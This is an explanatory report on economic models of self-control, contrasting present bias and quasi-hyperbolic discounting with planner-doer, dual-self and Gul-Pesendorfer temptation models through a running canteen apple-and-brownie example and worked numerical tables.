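# Temptation costs and dual selves: alternatives to present bias in explaining self-control

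## Self-control problems and the standard present-bias model

In economics, a self-control problem is a conflict between what a person plans to do and what the same person does at the time. Most economists who model such conflicts start from present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. Others start from temptation, and assume that resisting a tempting option is itself unpleasant. The two approaches often predict the same behaviour, but they disagree about when a tempting option does harm, and so about which of a person's choices show what that person really wants.

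Suppose a canteen offers an apple or a brownie for dessert every day. On Monday, someone who eats there plans to have the apple on Tuesday. On Tuesday they take the brownie, although the desserts are the same and they have learnt nothing new about either, and by the evening they are planning to have an apple on Wednesday. Suppose the same person would also pay a little extra to eat at a canteen without brownies, even though they expect to turn the brownie down if it is there. Textbook choice theory explains neither behaviour. It predicts that someone who ranks the apple first will take it, and that they will pay nothing to remove an option they would have refused.

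### Plans, menus and commitment

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), which set much of the field's vocabulary, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the same reversal outside the canteen. They ask the reader to choose in February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most would put the work off. This is a thought experiment, not data, but few readers will find it strange. Economists call preferences time-inconsistent when a person ranks two dated outcomes one way from a distance and the other way up close.

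Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when people abandon their own plans. In his model, a person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, giving each date a weight that depends on how far off it is. Later, the person recalculates with every remaining date now closer. The new plan is sure to match the old one only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each further step of delay, which economists call exponential discounting. The relative weight of any two dates then stays the same, so 1958 counts for as much relative to 1957 whether the person is choosing in 1956 or in 1957. Under any other pattern, the person may abandon a plan that was sensible when they made it. Strotz supposed that most people are born with a pattern that overweights the near future, and that their upbringing conceals it.

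A person who foresees this can respond in two ways. They can plan only what they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Or they can commit themselves in advance, which he thought people often paid to do. His examples include Christmas Clubs, which were savings schemes with poor returns, and his own salary, which he took in twelve instalments instead of nine even though he lost interest by doing so.

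Commitment means binding a later choice in this way, by choosing a smaller menu or a penalty in advance. A menu here is the set of options from which a person will later choose. On Monday, the person at the canteen chooses between a menu with an apple and a brownie and a menu with only an apple. They choose the dessert itself on Tuesday. Standard theory predicts that nobody will pay for the shorter menu, so economists who look for self-control problems are especially interested in people who do.

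### Beta and delta

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the usual formula for present bias in 1968 to model saving across generations. They supposed that parents care equally about their children's and their grandchildren's consumption but more about their own, and that each generation feels the same way. Parents then want their children to save more than the children will choose to. According to the Nobel Prize (2006) committee's survey of Phelps's work, a policy that forces every generation to save more can therefore leave every generation better off, although no generation gains from the rise in its own saving alone.

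In 1997 David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, put one person's successive selves in the place of the generations. At each moment the person values a stream of payoffs as

payoff now + β × (δ × payoff next period + δ² × payoff the period after + …)

Delta (δ) represents ordinary impatience and applies equally to every period of delay. Beta (β), a number between 0 and 1, is an extra discount applied once to all future payoffs. When beta is 1, the formula is exponential discounting. Laibson drew his curve with a beta of 0.6 and a delta of 0.99, which gives weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582 for today and the next three periods. Delaying a payoff from today to the next period reduces its weight by about 41 per cent, and each further period reduces the remaining weight by 1 per cent.

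The conflict arises because future dates eventually become the present. Today, a person discounts the later of two neighbouring future dates relative to the earlier one only by delta. When the earlier date arrives, the person also discounts the later one by beta, so someone who was nearly indifferent to a one-period delay last month now strongly objects to it. Laibson called this quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it imitates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later of people. O'Donoghue and Rabin coined "present-biased preferences" to name the human trait rather than the curve.

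Delta alone cannot produce a lapse in self-control. In *Time Preference*, an overview of how researchers measure time preferences, Stephen Cheung (2024) stresses that ordinary impatience makes people near-sighted in general but does not predict that they will be impulsive or succumb to temptation. A very impatient person with a beta of 1 who eats a brownie on Tuesday had already planned on Monday to eat it. To distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience, experimenters typically offer a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, once with the sooner reward available immediately and once with both rewards pushed into the future. Someone who waits for the larger reward in the second case but not in the first appears present-biased. In a stricter test, experimenters repeat the choice between the future rewards when the sooner one becomes available. Experiments with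 money are harder to interpret because an immediate payment may also be more credible or easier to collect than a promised one, and an experimenter who overlooks this will overestimate present bias.

### The apple and the brownie

Suppose the apple gives utility of 0 when eaten and 10 later, through better health and the absence of regret, while the brownie gives 4 when eaten and 2 later. Delta is 1, so only beta discounts future utility. On Monday both desserts lie in the future, so the apple is worth 10β and the brownie 6β, and the person plans to have the apple for any positive beta. On Tuesday the brownie's immediate 4 is no longer discounted. The apple is still worth 10β, but the brownie is now worth 4 + 2β, so the person takes the brownie if beta is below 0.5.

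| Beta | Apple on Tuesday | Brownie on Tuesday | Choice | Gain from removing the brownie (long-run criterion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Apple | 0 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 5.4 | Apple | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.8 | Brownie | 4 |

The last column measures welfare by the long-run criterion, because the person's Monday and Tuesday selves disagree. This criterion uses the person's preferences with the extra discount beta removed. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe it as the view from a fictitious period 0, in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. By this criterion, the apple is worth 10 and the brownie 6. With a beta of 0.4, the person gives in and eats the brownie, so taking it off the menu raises their welfare from 6 to 10, a gain of 4. With a beta of 0.7, they eat the apple either way, and the gain is 0.

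Applying the long-run criterion means overriding the preferences of one of a person's selves. On Tuesday a person with a beta of 0.4 values the brownie at 4.8 and the apple at 4, so removing the brownie leaves that day's self worse off by 0.8. Strotz thought this disagreement made the idea of respecting a consumer's choices meaningless, since a person over time is effectively many different people. He was still willing to trust people's judgment about dates that are not close, which is similar to the long-run criterion. O'Donoghue and Rabin are more confident in the criterion, partly because the obvious alternative, counting a change as an improvement only if every self approves, often gives no verdict even when nearly all the selves agree.

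### Who sees the lapse coming

With a beta of 0.4, a naive person, who does not foresee their own lapses, confidently expects to eat the apple on Tuesday. They see no use in removing the brownie from the menu and will pay nothing for it. A sophisticated person foresees eating the brownie and will pay to remove it. How much they will pay depends on when they feel the loss of the money. If they feel it on Monday, they discount the future gain of 4 to 1.6 and refuse any higher price. A person's willingness to pay for commitment can therefore understate how much it benefits them.

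Many people seem to fall between the two types. In a lecture, Laibson (2018) describes a sophisticated smoker who says "I won't quit smoking next week, though I wish I would", and a naive one who keeps promising to quit after years of failure. He also describes partly naive people, who know that they will be present-biased but underestimate by how much. In the canteen example, a small error can be as bad as a large one. Someone with a true beta of 0.4 who believes it will be 0.6 expects to resist, because 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5, and turns down commitment just as a fully naive person would. Someone with the same true beta who believes it will be 0.45 expects to give in and pays for commitment.

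O'Donoghue and Rabin use a pair of examples about the cinema to show that foresight does not always help. In the example where it does help, a person must miss one of the next four Saturday films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, to write a report. Beta is 0.5, so future losses get half weight. Someone without present bias would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the worst film. The naive person keeps putting it off, because missing next Saturday's film at half weight seems a smaller loss than missing today's, and so misses the film worth 13. The sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday, because they foresee that if they put it off again they will keep doing so until the last. By the long-run criterion, the sophisticated person loses 2 compared with writing it on the first Saturday, and the naive person loses 10.

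In the other example the person has a coupon for a single film, so the pleasure comes at once and waiting is the hard part. The naive person holds out for Depp until the third Saturday and then gives in to the film worth 8. The sophisticated person does worse, because expecting to give in later leaves less reason to hold out now. They know they would take the 8 on the third Saturday. At half weight that is worth 4 on the second Saturday, so they would take the 5 then. That 5 is worth 2.5 at half weight on the first Saturday, so they take the 3 immediately. This time the sophisticated person loses 10 and the naive person loses 5.

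Commitment would help the sophisticated filmgoer, and many ordinary assets could provide it. Laibson points to assets that pay well over many years but poorly to anyone who wants the money right away. At the end of 1994 American households held domestic assets of $28.5 trillion, and he counts over two-thirds of them as illiquid, mostly assets such as pensions, life insurance, houses and land. In Harvard Magazine's *Purse Strings of the Heart* (2001) he describes households that build up such wealth while borrowing aggressively on their credit cards, which is roughly what the formula predicts of people who are patient about the future and impatient about today. But Laibson acknowledges that people also hold illiquid assets for other reasons. They buy houses to live in and hold pensions for the returns and tax breaks, so the totals are weak evidence of how much they want commitment.

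Strotz was puzzled that people do not commit themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. People don't know exactly what they will want or what will be available, so keeping more options open can be useful. Uncertainty can also make commitment more attractive, which gives the present-bias model a partial answer to the second puzzle. A person who expects to refuse the brownie may not be certain of it. If their beta is 0.7 on nine days in ten and 0.4 on the tenth, removing the brownie is worth 0.4 a day on average by the long-run criterion, and a sophisticated person would pay something for that. Someone who pays even though they are sure they would refuse would be a real difficulty for the model.

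### The option that nobody takes

Under present bias, an option that a person refuses in a single choice from a single menu does them no harm. The person with a beta of 0.7 values refusing the brownie at 7 and eating it at 5.4, so they refuse. The model subtracts nothing for the effort of refusing, whether it took no thought or a miserable quarter of an hour at the counter. An unchosen option can do harm when there are several choices over time. The sophisticated filmgoer never sees the film worth 8 but is worse off because it is showing. They know they would choose it on the third Saturday, and this changes what they choose on the first. If the cinema cancelled it, they would wait for the Depp film.

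The rival models reject this. Shefrin and Thaler's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978) criticized Strotz and others for discussing commitment without dealing directly with self-control, and modeled a person as a far-sighted planner in conflict with a short-sighted doer. In Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the presence of the brownie can make someone worse off even if they eat the apple. Paying to remove an option one is certain to refuse can therefore make sense, because it avoids the strain of refusing it.

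The disagreement has practical consequences for a value learner, meaning a system that infers what a person values from their behaviour or statements in order to act on it. A simple example is a program that plans the canteen's menu from its sales records. Suppose the records show that the person bought a brownie. If they are just fond of brownies and planned to have one, the program should order more. If they are present-biased with a beta of 0.4, the purchase reflects Tuesday's urge, Monday's plan is the better guide to their long-run interests, and dropping the brownie would make them better off by 4. Now suppose the records show an apple every day. If the person is present-biased with a steady beta of 0.7, the brownie does them no harm and the program can leave it on the menu. But if resisting is unpleasant, the brownie may be making every one of those lunches worse, and the sales records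 wouldn't show it.

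## Planner-doer and dual-self models

The present-bias model leaves out the effort of refusing a brownie. Shefrin and Thaler account for that effort by modeling a person as two decision-makers. They circulated their theory as a working paper in 1977 and published it in 1981, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed it among Thaler's contributions when he won the economics prize.

Shefrin and Thaler started from a distinction drawn by Donald McIntosh, who wrote on the psychology of rational action. A person's purposes can change from one day to the next, which is the problem Strotz modelled. A person's purposes can also conflict at a single moment, as when someone wants a brownie and also wants not to eat it. Shefrin and Thaler thought self-control made no sense without this simultaneous conflict.

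### One planner and a doer for each period

In their model a person has a fixed total income to spend over a number of periods and can borrow freely against later income. The person consists of one "doer" for each period and a single "planner". The doer in period t decides how much to spend, cₜ, and cares only about the enjoyment this brings, Zₜ(cₜ), which always rises with spending. The planner ranks spending plans by a function V of all the doers' enjoyment, but does none of the spending. If nothing restrains the doer in period 1, that doer borrows against all later income and spends everything.

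The planner has two tools. One is a rule that limits what a doer can choose, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays out a fixed amount each period. The other is willpower, which leaves the doer's choices open but changes how much the doer enjoys spending. Shefrin and Thaler write the doer's enjoyment as Zₜ(cₜ, θₜ) and suggest thinking of θₜ as guilt. More guilt makes each extra dollar less enjoyable, so the doer stops spending sooner. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt also lowers the doer's total enjoyment, so using willpower makes the doer worse off. Today's doer spends less and enjoys each dollar less, while later doers inherit more money and need less guilt themselves. The planner adds guilt until adding more would hurt today's doer as much as it would help later doers.

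Suppose the person has $100 for two days and the planner wants $50 spent on each. An allowance of $50 a day achieves this without making the spending less enjoyable. With guilt alone, the planner might let the doer spend $60 on the first day and feel bad about it, because getting the doer to spend only $50 would take more guilt than it was worth.

Rules look like the better tool here, but they cannot adapt to circumstances. To explain how people combine rules with discretion, Shefrin and Thaler compare a person to a small bank. The owner decides on loans using both a credit-scoring formula and interviews, which can reveal things a form misses. The owner then hires an equally skilled employee to do the job. The employee doesn't keep the profits and may become careless or dishonest, so the interviews may no longer be worth their cost. The owner can use only the formula, let the employee overrule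 it only in borderline cases, forbid loans to the employee's friends, or check a sample of the interviews.

People use similar devices on themselves. They join pension plans and go to "fat farms", where they pay not to be fed. Some alcoholics take a drug that makes them ill if they drink. Academics agree to give a paper at a conference so that they will have to write it. Shefrin and Thaler also borrow George Ainslie's idea of a bet with oneself. One doughnut makes no difference to a dieter's weight, so the dieter treats each doughnut as breaking a lifelong rule, which makes the stakes high enough to matter.

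These examples illustrate the theory but do not test it well, because a sophisticated person with present bias would also join a pension plan or promise to give a paper. Guilt and private rules fit the planner-doer model more closely, because they work without removing any options.

According to Shefrin (2020), in *Unfinished business*, the 1981 model still lacked a proper account of temptation and of how people mentally divide their money. Shefrin and Thaler (1988), in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*, tried to add both. They divided a household's wealth into current income, current assets and future income, and assumed that the temptation to spend is greatest for current income and least for future income. Under this assumption, a dollar of take-home pay and a dollar in a pension are not interchangeable, even for a household that can borrow as much as it likes. Paying into a pension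 makes saving easier because it moves money to where it is less tempting to spend.

### Turning the conflict into a price

Shefrin and Thaler's formal model covers only saving and spending, and it leaves the cost of willpower somewhat vague. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, built a more general model that specifies this cost. It has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, one for each period. All of them enjoy a dessert equally at the moment of eating it, but the short-run selves ignore everything that happens afterwards.

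In each period, the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to use. Self-control lowers the enjoyment of both selves and can change which option the short-run self likes best. The short-run self then takes the option it likes best. Because it acts only once and doesn't care about the future, it has no reason to act strategically, and the long-run self can predict its choice exactly.

This predictability turns a game between two selves into an ordinary choice. For every option there is a cheapest amount of self-control that will get the short-run self to take it. The cost of the option is the enjoyment lost by using that amount, and it is zero for whatever the short-run self would have taken anyway. The long-run self can therefore have any option at a known price, and Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcome is the same as if one person chose actions to maximise

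the discounted sum, over all periods, of (enjoyment now − cost of self-control)

They then assume that the cost depends only on how enjoyable the chosen option is now and how enjoyable the best available option would have been. In the simplest case it is proportional to the difference:

cost = γ × (highest enjoyment available now − enjoyment of the option taken)

Gamma (γ) is the cost of self-control per unit of present enjoyment forgone. At the canteen, the brownie gives 4 now and 2 later, and the apple gives 0 now and 10 later. Taking the apple means forgoing 4 units of present enjoyment, so the self-control cost is 4γ and the apple's net value is 10 − 4γ. Taking the brownie requires no self-control, so its value is 6. The person takes the apple if γ is below 1.

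| Unit cost of self-control | Apple, after the cost of resisting | Brownie | Choice | Gain from removing the brownie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Apple | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 6 | Apple | 3 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 6 | Brownie | 4 |

The middle row describes the person from the start of this report who pays to eat where there are no brownies, even though they are sure they would refuse one. They resist the brownie and end with 7, but would have had 10 if it hadn't been in front of them. Ordering on Monday would also give them 10, because Monday's short-run self is unaffected by Tuesday's dessert and the long-run self can therefore commit at practically no self-control cost. The same difference between the two days explains why a person with a unit cost of 1.25 plans on Monday to have the apple but takes the brownie on Tuesday.

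In a single choice like this one, maximising current enjoyment plus later payoffs, minus the cost of self-control, leads to exactly the same choice as present bias with later payoffs multiplied by β = 1/(1 + γ), where γ is the unit cost of self-control. A unit cost of 0.75 corresponds to a β of about 0.57, a unit cost of 1.25 to about 0.44, and the threshold of 1 to the β of 0.5 in the earlier example.

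But the two models give different advice about someone who lapses. If a friend persuades someone with a beta of 0.44 to take the apple while the brownie is still on offer, that person's welfare rises from 6 to 10 by the long-run criterion. If the person instead has a unit cost of 1.25, persuading them to resist lowers their welfare from 6 to 5. Giving in was the right decision for them with the brownie on offer, and only removing the brownie would help.

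Fudenberg and Levine conclude that restricting when shops can sell cigarettes could make some people smoke more. Some smokers buy cigarettes by the pack, although cartons are much cheaper, to avoid keeping a large supply in the house. If shops could sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month, some of these smokers would stock up on cartons and face more temptation at home. Others might smoke less or quit, and Fudenberg and Levine don't claim to know which group is larger.

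### Delay, saving and small bets

The same self-control cost explains why people put off unpleasant tasks. In Fudenberg and Levine's version, a person decides each day whether to do a task that brings lasting benefits from the next day on or to enjoy some leisure, whose value varies with things like the weather. Waiting takes no self-control because leisure is the most enjoyable option, while doing the task has a self-control cost of γ times the value of the leisure forgone. The best policy is to wait until the value of leisure is low enough. The higher γ is, the lower that value has to be, and the longer the person puts off the task.

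The dual-self model also stops matching present bias when a task can be delayed. In the earlier example, a person must miss one of four Saturday films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, to write a report. A sophisticated person with a beta of 0.5 writes it on the second Saturday. A dual-self person with the corresponding unit cost of 1 writes it on the first, because missing the film worth 3 then costs 6 in all, compared with 13 for being forced to write on the last Saturday. If the unit cost is above about 3.3, the dual-self person leaves the report to the last Saturday, and no unit cost makes them plan to write it on the second or third.

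Fudenberg and Levine regard the second-Saturday answer as an artefact, since with five Saturdays the sophisticated person would act on the first, third or fifth. Their model gives a different answer because its long-run self counts every future cost of self-control. They credit O'Donoghue and Loewenstein with showing that if today's long-run self ignores those future costs, the model becomes ordinary quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Fudenberg and Levine's own prediction has a weakness too, because without uncertainty a person either acts at once or never acts voluntarily. They reply, reasonably, that real tasks nearly always involve some uncertainty, but they offer no data on how much it would take to produce the delays we see.

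If spending gives logarithmic utility and a person can spend all of their wealth at any time, the model also implies that they save a fraction δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of it each period. With δ = 0.9, they would save 90 per cent if self-control had no cost (γ = 0) and about 82 per cent if its unit cost, γ, were 1.

Most people keep their wealth out of reach, however, and this leads to a less obvious result about risk. Fudenberg and Levine imagine someone who visits a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and then a nightclub. At the bank, the long-run self withdraws exactly as much cash as it wants spent, and at the nightclub the short-run self spends all of it, so no self-control is needed. But if the person unexpectedly wins money at the nightclub, saving any of it takes self-control. If the win is smaller than roughly γ times the cash in their pocket, saving isn't worth the effort and they spend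 it all. They save part of any larger win. With $300 in cash and a unit cost of self-control (γ) of 0.05, the cut-off is $15.

In the dual-self model, people judge small bets against the cash in their pocket and large bets against their lifetime wealth. This resolves a paradox that Rabin published in 2000. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. Under standard theory, someone who does so at every wealth level below $350,000 must also, with $340,000, turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, which is absurd. A person in the dual-self model with logarithmic utility rejects the small bet if they have $2,100 or less in their pocket, and accepts the large one if their wealth is at least $4,026.

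The calculation is weak evidence for a cost of self-control. Fudenberg and Levine point out that quasi-hyperbolic discounting with the same bank and nightclub gives identical predictions. The result comes from separating pocket cash from savings, and either model can explain why people do that. Fudenberg and Levine also admit that nobody understands very well why money, which people can't consume directly, tempts them.

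### Cake, fruit salad and a seven-digit number

An experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), which Fudenberg and Levine describe in detail, provides evidence that resisting temptation uses up some mental resource. The experimenters asked people to memorise a number with either two or seven digits and then walk to another room to report it. On the way, they passed a table offering chocolate cake and fruit salad and took a ticket for one of them. Some people saw the actual desserts, and others saw only photographs.

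When the desserts were real, 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, significantly more than the 41 per cent of those remembering two. With photographs, the figures were nearly the same, at 45 and 42 per cent. Ward and Mann (2000) found a similar effect when they gave people trying to restrain their eating a memory task combined with a reaction-time task. That supports the general effect but isn't a replication of the cake experiment, whose striking result rests on one comparison with real food.

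To explain the result, a model needs the memory task to make resisting more costly. A linear cost of effort cannot do this if memory and self-control simply draw on a common supply of mental effort. Suppose each unit of effort costs the person at the canteen 0.75, remembering a number takes 3 units, and refusing the brownie takes 4. Refusing then adds 3 to the total cost whether or not the person is remembering a number, so the person still takes the apple.

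The answer changes if each further unit of effort costs more than the one before, which economists call a convex cost. In this example, the total cost of effort is its square divided by 8. With nothing to remember, refusing the brownie costs 16/8 = 2, which leaves the apple with a net value of 8, so the person takes it. With 3 units already in use, refusing raises effort from 3 to 7 and the total cost from 9/8 to 49/8. Refusing now costs 5, which leaves the apple with a net value of only 5, so the person takes the brownie.

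The experiment alone does not establish this conclusion. As Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge, a straight-line cost whose slope rises with memory load would fit the results equally well, and so would a beta that falls under load. They prefer convexity because they find it odd that remembering digits would make further self-control harder but exercising self-control would not. They also cite psychologists' evidence, since contested, that self-control is a limited resource. Convex costs also predict that adding an option can reverse a person's preference between two others, even if they don't choose the new one, and testing this could settle the matter. Suppose the canteen adds a sundae that gives 8 now and −5 later, and there is nothing to memorise. Refusing the sundae for the apple costs 64/8 = 8, so the apple is worth 2. Refusing it for the brownie costs 2, so the brownie is worth 4, and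 the sundae itself is worth 3. A person who would have taken the apple now takes the brownie. With a straight-line cost, the sundae could never change which of the other two they preferred.

### Two temptations a moment apart

Convex costs created a new problem, which Fudenberg and Levine (2012) address in *Timing and Self-Control*. Suppose a person chooses between an apple and a brownie twice. If the choices fall in different periods, each refusal costs 2, so the person takes both apples and ends with 16. If the choices are simultaneous, refusing both brownies means forgoing 8 at once, which costs 8 and leaves 12. Taking one brownie and refusing the other is better, because it leaves 14. The 2006 model therefore predicts different behaviour for simultaneous choices and choices in consecutive periods, however short the periods are.

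They solve this by treating willpower as a stock that self-control depletes and that recovers over time, adapting a model by Ozdenoren, Salant and Silverman. One second after the first refusal, the stock has hardly recovered, so the second refusal costs 6 instead of 2. The person resists the first brownie, gives in to the second, and ends with 14 as before. If the choices are a day apart and the stock has recovered, the person resists both.

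A stock that runs down also explains why someone might hold out against a temptation for a while and then either yield or pay to have it removed. In this model a person can foresee such behaviour and plan it from the start, though observers tend to read it as a broken resolution. The stock matters only when some part of the process is non-linear. Fudenberg and Levine prove that with linear costs and steady recovery, people choose exactly as they would without it. As suggestive evidence they cite an experiment by Houser and colleagues, who paid people to do tasks with a web browser available and let them pay to have it removed. Some people waited before paying, but the instructions didn't say when they would have another chance, so the delay may have had other causes.

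The 2006 model had a related problem with commitment. Ordering the apple takes no self-control if the person does it one period ahead and the full effort of self-control if they do it in the same period, but the theory doesn't specify whether a period lasts a minute or a month. The 2012 paper replaces the completely short-sighted selves with "shorter-run" ones who care somewhat about the future, though less than the long-run self does. Committing a minute ahead is then nearly as hard as refusing on the spot, and it gets steadily easier the further ahead the person commits.

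That fits the way people discount money better than a single drop after the present does. Myerson and Green (1995) asked people what immediate sum they would value as much as $1,000 after various delays. The implied yearly interest rate was 132 per cent over the first week, 82 per cent over the rest of the first month and about 41 per cent over the next five months, and it fell to 6.6 per cent for the longest delays. The money was hypothetical, but Fudenberg and Levine cite a later study with real payments that found a smaller but still gradual decline.

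### Whose utility counts

By 2006 other economists had built their own dual-self models, with different assumptions about the cost of self-control. As Fudenberg and Levine describe it, Benhabib and Bisin's 2004 model has a "cognitive control center" that either takes over or doesn't. Taking over has the same cost whatever the temptation, and chance cues make temptation stronger on some days than on others. The person uses control only when giving in would lose them more than control costs. In the canteen, someone with a control cost of 3 would refuse the brownie, since giving in loses 4, but would accept something that lost them only 2. The impulsive side may look ahead in this model, but it behaves as if the control centre didn't exist, and Fudenberg and Levine ask how it could keep making that mistake.

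| Model | Whose utility counts as the person's | What resisting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | The long-run view, against the wishes of the self at the counter | Nothing |
| Shefrin and Thaler | The planner's, which is built from the doers' enjoyment | Enjoyment lost through guilt |
| Fudenberg and Levine | The long-run self's, which includes each short-run self's enjoyment | An amount that grows with the present enjoyment forgone |
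| Benhabib and Bisin | The long-run self's | A fixed amount each time |

Fudenberg and Levine think the long-run self's preferences are the obvious standard for judging welfare in their model. The long-run self enjoys a brownie exactly as much as the short-run self does and differs only in taking the future into account, so using its preferences does not overrule anyone's tastes. They think the right standard is less clear with quasi-hyperbolic preferences, or with two selves who like different things. Their argument depends on the assumption that the selves share the same tastes, which may well be false for a smoker who hates being a smoker. They also separate what is good for a person from who should decide. Someone can believe that people make mistakes and still think that governments should nearly always go by what people choose, because officials might judge no better.

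Neither model requires people to literally have two selves. Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave "as if" they had two sets of preferences, and Thaler, writing for Chicago Booth, places the planner and the doer among theories meant to describe how people actually behave. Fudenberg and Levine call the language of selves suggestive and say their model applies equally well to one self with two interacting subsystems. They cite brain scans by McClure and colleagues (2004), in which some regions responded mainly to choices with an immediate reward and others responded regardless of delay. But they concede that the brain processes rewards in many places and that top-down control by a single planner is a crude picture of how it works.

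This is an adequate defence of the predictions, because the selves disappear from the final formula, which contains one person, one set of enjoyments and a cost. But quite different stories lead to the same preferences. With a linear cost, the dual-self model satisfies the axioms that Gul and Pesendorfer use for temptation, and they assume nothing about selves. Bénabou and Pycia (2002) get preferences that satisfy the same axioms from a planner and a doer who spend resources fighting for control. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending, so a planner who spends three times as much as the doer wins three times in four. In the dual-self model the person bears a cost to change what they want, whereas here they spend resources on a fight that they may still lose. If the selves are only a metaphor, the cost is the only thing left in the formula that could hurt anyone,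 so whether a person who takes the apple really ends the day with 7 instead of 10 depends on whether they feel that cost.

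## Temptation preferences: how an option never chosen can lower welfare

Fudenberg and Levine assume that self-control has a cost and work out how people will then behave. Gul and Pesendorfer, whose model has only one self, instead start from a person's choices between menus and ask which patterns would show that resisting temptation has a cost.

As in the canteen example, the person first chooses a menu and later chooses from it. Kreps introduced this setting in 1979 to study people who like to keep their options open. Lipman and Pesendorfer's survey of such models, *Temptation* (2011), explains why the first choice is worth studying. Someone who simply enjoys brownies and someone who wishes they could avoid them may both eat one on Tuesday, but only the second will look on Monday for a canteen without brownies.

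Suppose a person prefers a menu with only an apple to a menu with only a brownie. If brownies don't tempt them, they value a menu with both exactly as much as the apple alone. If they expect to give in to temptation, they value it only as much as the brownie alone. A self-control type, who is tempted but expects to resist, ranks it strictly in between. It is worse than the apple alone because the brownie tempts them, and better than the brownie alone because they will eat the apple. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, contrasts this with present bias, under which someone who expects to resist has no reason to want the shorter menu.

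### Four axioms about menus

Gul and Pesendorfer impose four axioms on how a person ranks menus. Two are familiar from standard theory. The first is that the person can compare any two menus, and if they prefer menu A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The second is that a small change in a menu's options never makes its value jump.

A third axiom, Independence, requires that if someone prefers menu A to menu B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and a third menu, C, to a coin toss between B and C. It also requires them not to care whether the coin lands before they choose a dessert or after they have decided what they would choose from each menu.

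The fourth axiom, Set Betweenness, allows for temptation. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining both must be no better than A and no worse than B. Standard theory is stricter and requires the combined menu to be exactly as good as A.

Gul and Pesendorfer derive Set Betweenness from three assumptions: an unchosen option never makes a person better off, people can rank options by how tempting they are, and only the most tempting option on a menu matters for temptation. Suppose two canteens merge their counters. Whatever a person takes from the merged counter was already on sale at one of the canteens, with no more temptation around it, so the merged counter cannot be better than the better canteen. The most tempting dessert was also on sale at one of the canteens. Someone who ate there can take their usual meal from the merged counter and feel no more tempted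 than before, so the merged counter cannot be worse than the worse canteen.

### The formula and the brownie

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus satisfies the four axioms if and only if two functions, u and v, exist such that the person ranks menus by

value of a menu = (largest u + v on the menu) − (largest v on the menu)

The commitment utility u measures how good an option is when it is the only one on the menu. With a single option the two v terms cancel and only u remains. The temptation utility v measures how strongly an option pulls at the moment of choice. The person takes the option with the largest sum of u and v, so the same formula can also be written as

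value of a menu = u of the option taken − (largest v on the menu − v of the option taken)

The bracket is the self-control cost, which is zero when the person chooses the most tempting option and positive otherwise.

In the running example, the apple has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the brownie has a u of 6. The outcome depends on the brownie's v.

| Brownie's v | Apple, u + v | Brownie, u + v | Choice | Value of the menu with both | Gain from removing the brownie |
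|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Apple | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | Apple | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | Brownie | 6 | 4 |

These numbers match the dual-self example, in which the brownie gives 4 more units of present enjoyment than the apple and each unit forgone lowers welfare by γ. If v equals γ times present enjoyment, the two formulas are identical, and the brownie's v is 3 when γ is 0.75 and 5 when γ is 1.25. Gul and Pesendorfer's version is more general because it doesn't tie v to present enjoyment, so it can also describe, for instance, a temptation to be selfish.

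A person can resist a temptation when its extra pull is smaller than the commitment utility they would lose by taking it. The brownie's u is 4 below the apple's, so the person resists a brownie with a v below 4 and gives in to one with a v above 4. Someone who gives in to a brownie with a v of 5 may still refuse a biscuit with a u of 6 and a v of 2. Gul and Pesendorfer reserve the term "overwhelming temptation" for people who find resisting so costly that they always take the most tempting option. These people are Strotz agents, and the theory covers them if its continuity axiom is weakened.

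### Reading u and v off choices

The proof shows how an observer could recover both functions from a person's ranking of menus. Given the first three axioms, a number can represent how much the person values each menu, and the u of an option is the number for the menu containing only that option.

To find v, the observer needs a menu on which the person resists temptation. One example is a menu of an apple and a brownie, where the brownie has a v of 3 and the menu is worth 7. The observer then replaces the brownie with a lottery that gives a brownie 90 per cent of the time and something else, such as cheesecake, 10 per cent of the time. If cheesecake has a u of 4 and a v of 8, the lottery has a v of 3.5. The person still takes the apple, but the menu is now worth 6.5. A 10 per cent chance of cheesecake has lowered the menu's value by 0.5, so cheesecake's v must be 5 higher than the brownie's.

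Replacing the brownie with a whole cheesecake would give the wrong answer, because the person would give in and the menu's value would fall by 3, to 4. With only a small chance of cheesecake, the person keeps taking the apple, so only the temptation changes. Gul and Pesendorfer show that every finite menu is worth the same as some menu of at most two options, so measurements on pairs are enough to value longer menus.

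For someone who sometimes resists, u and v share a scale, so rescaling one requires rescaling the other by the same factor. The 3 units this person loses by resisting can therefore be compared with the 4 units they would lose by eating the brownie.

### Why the person never changes their mind

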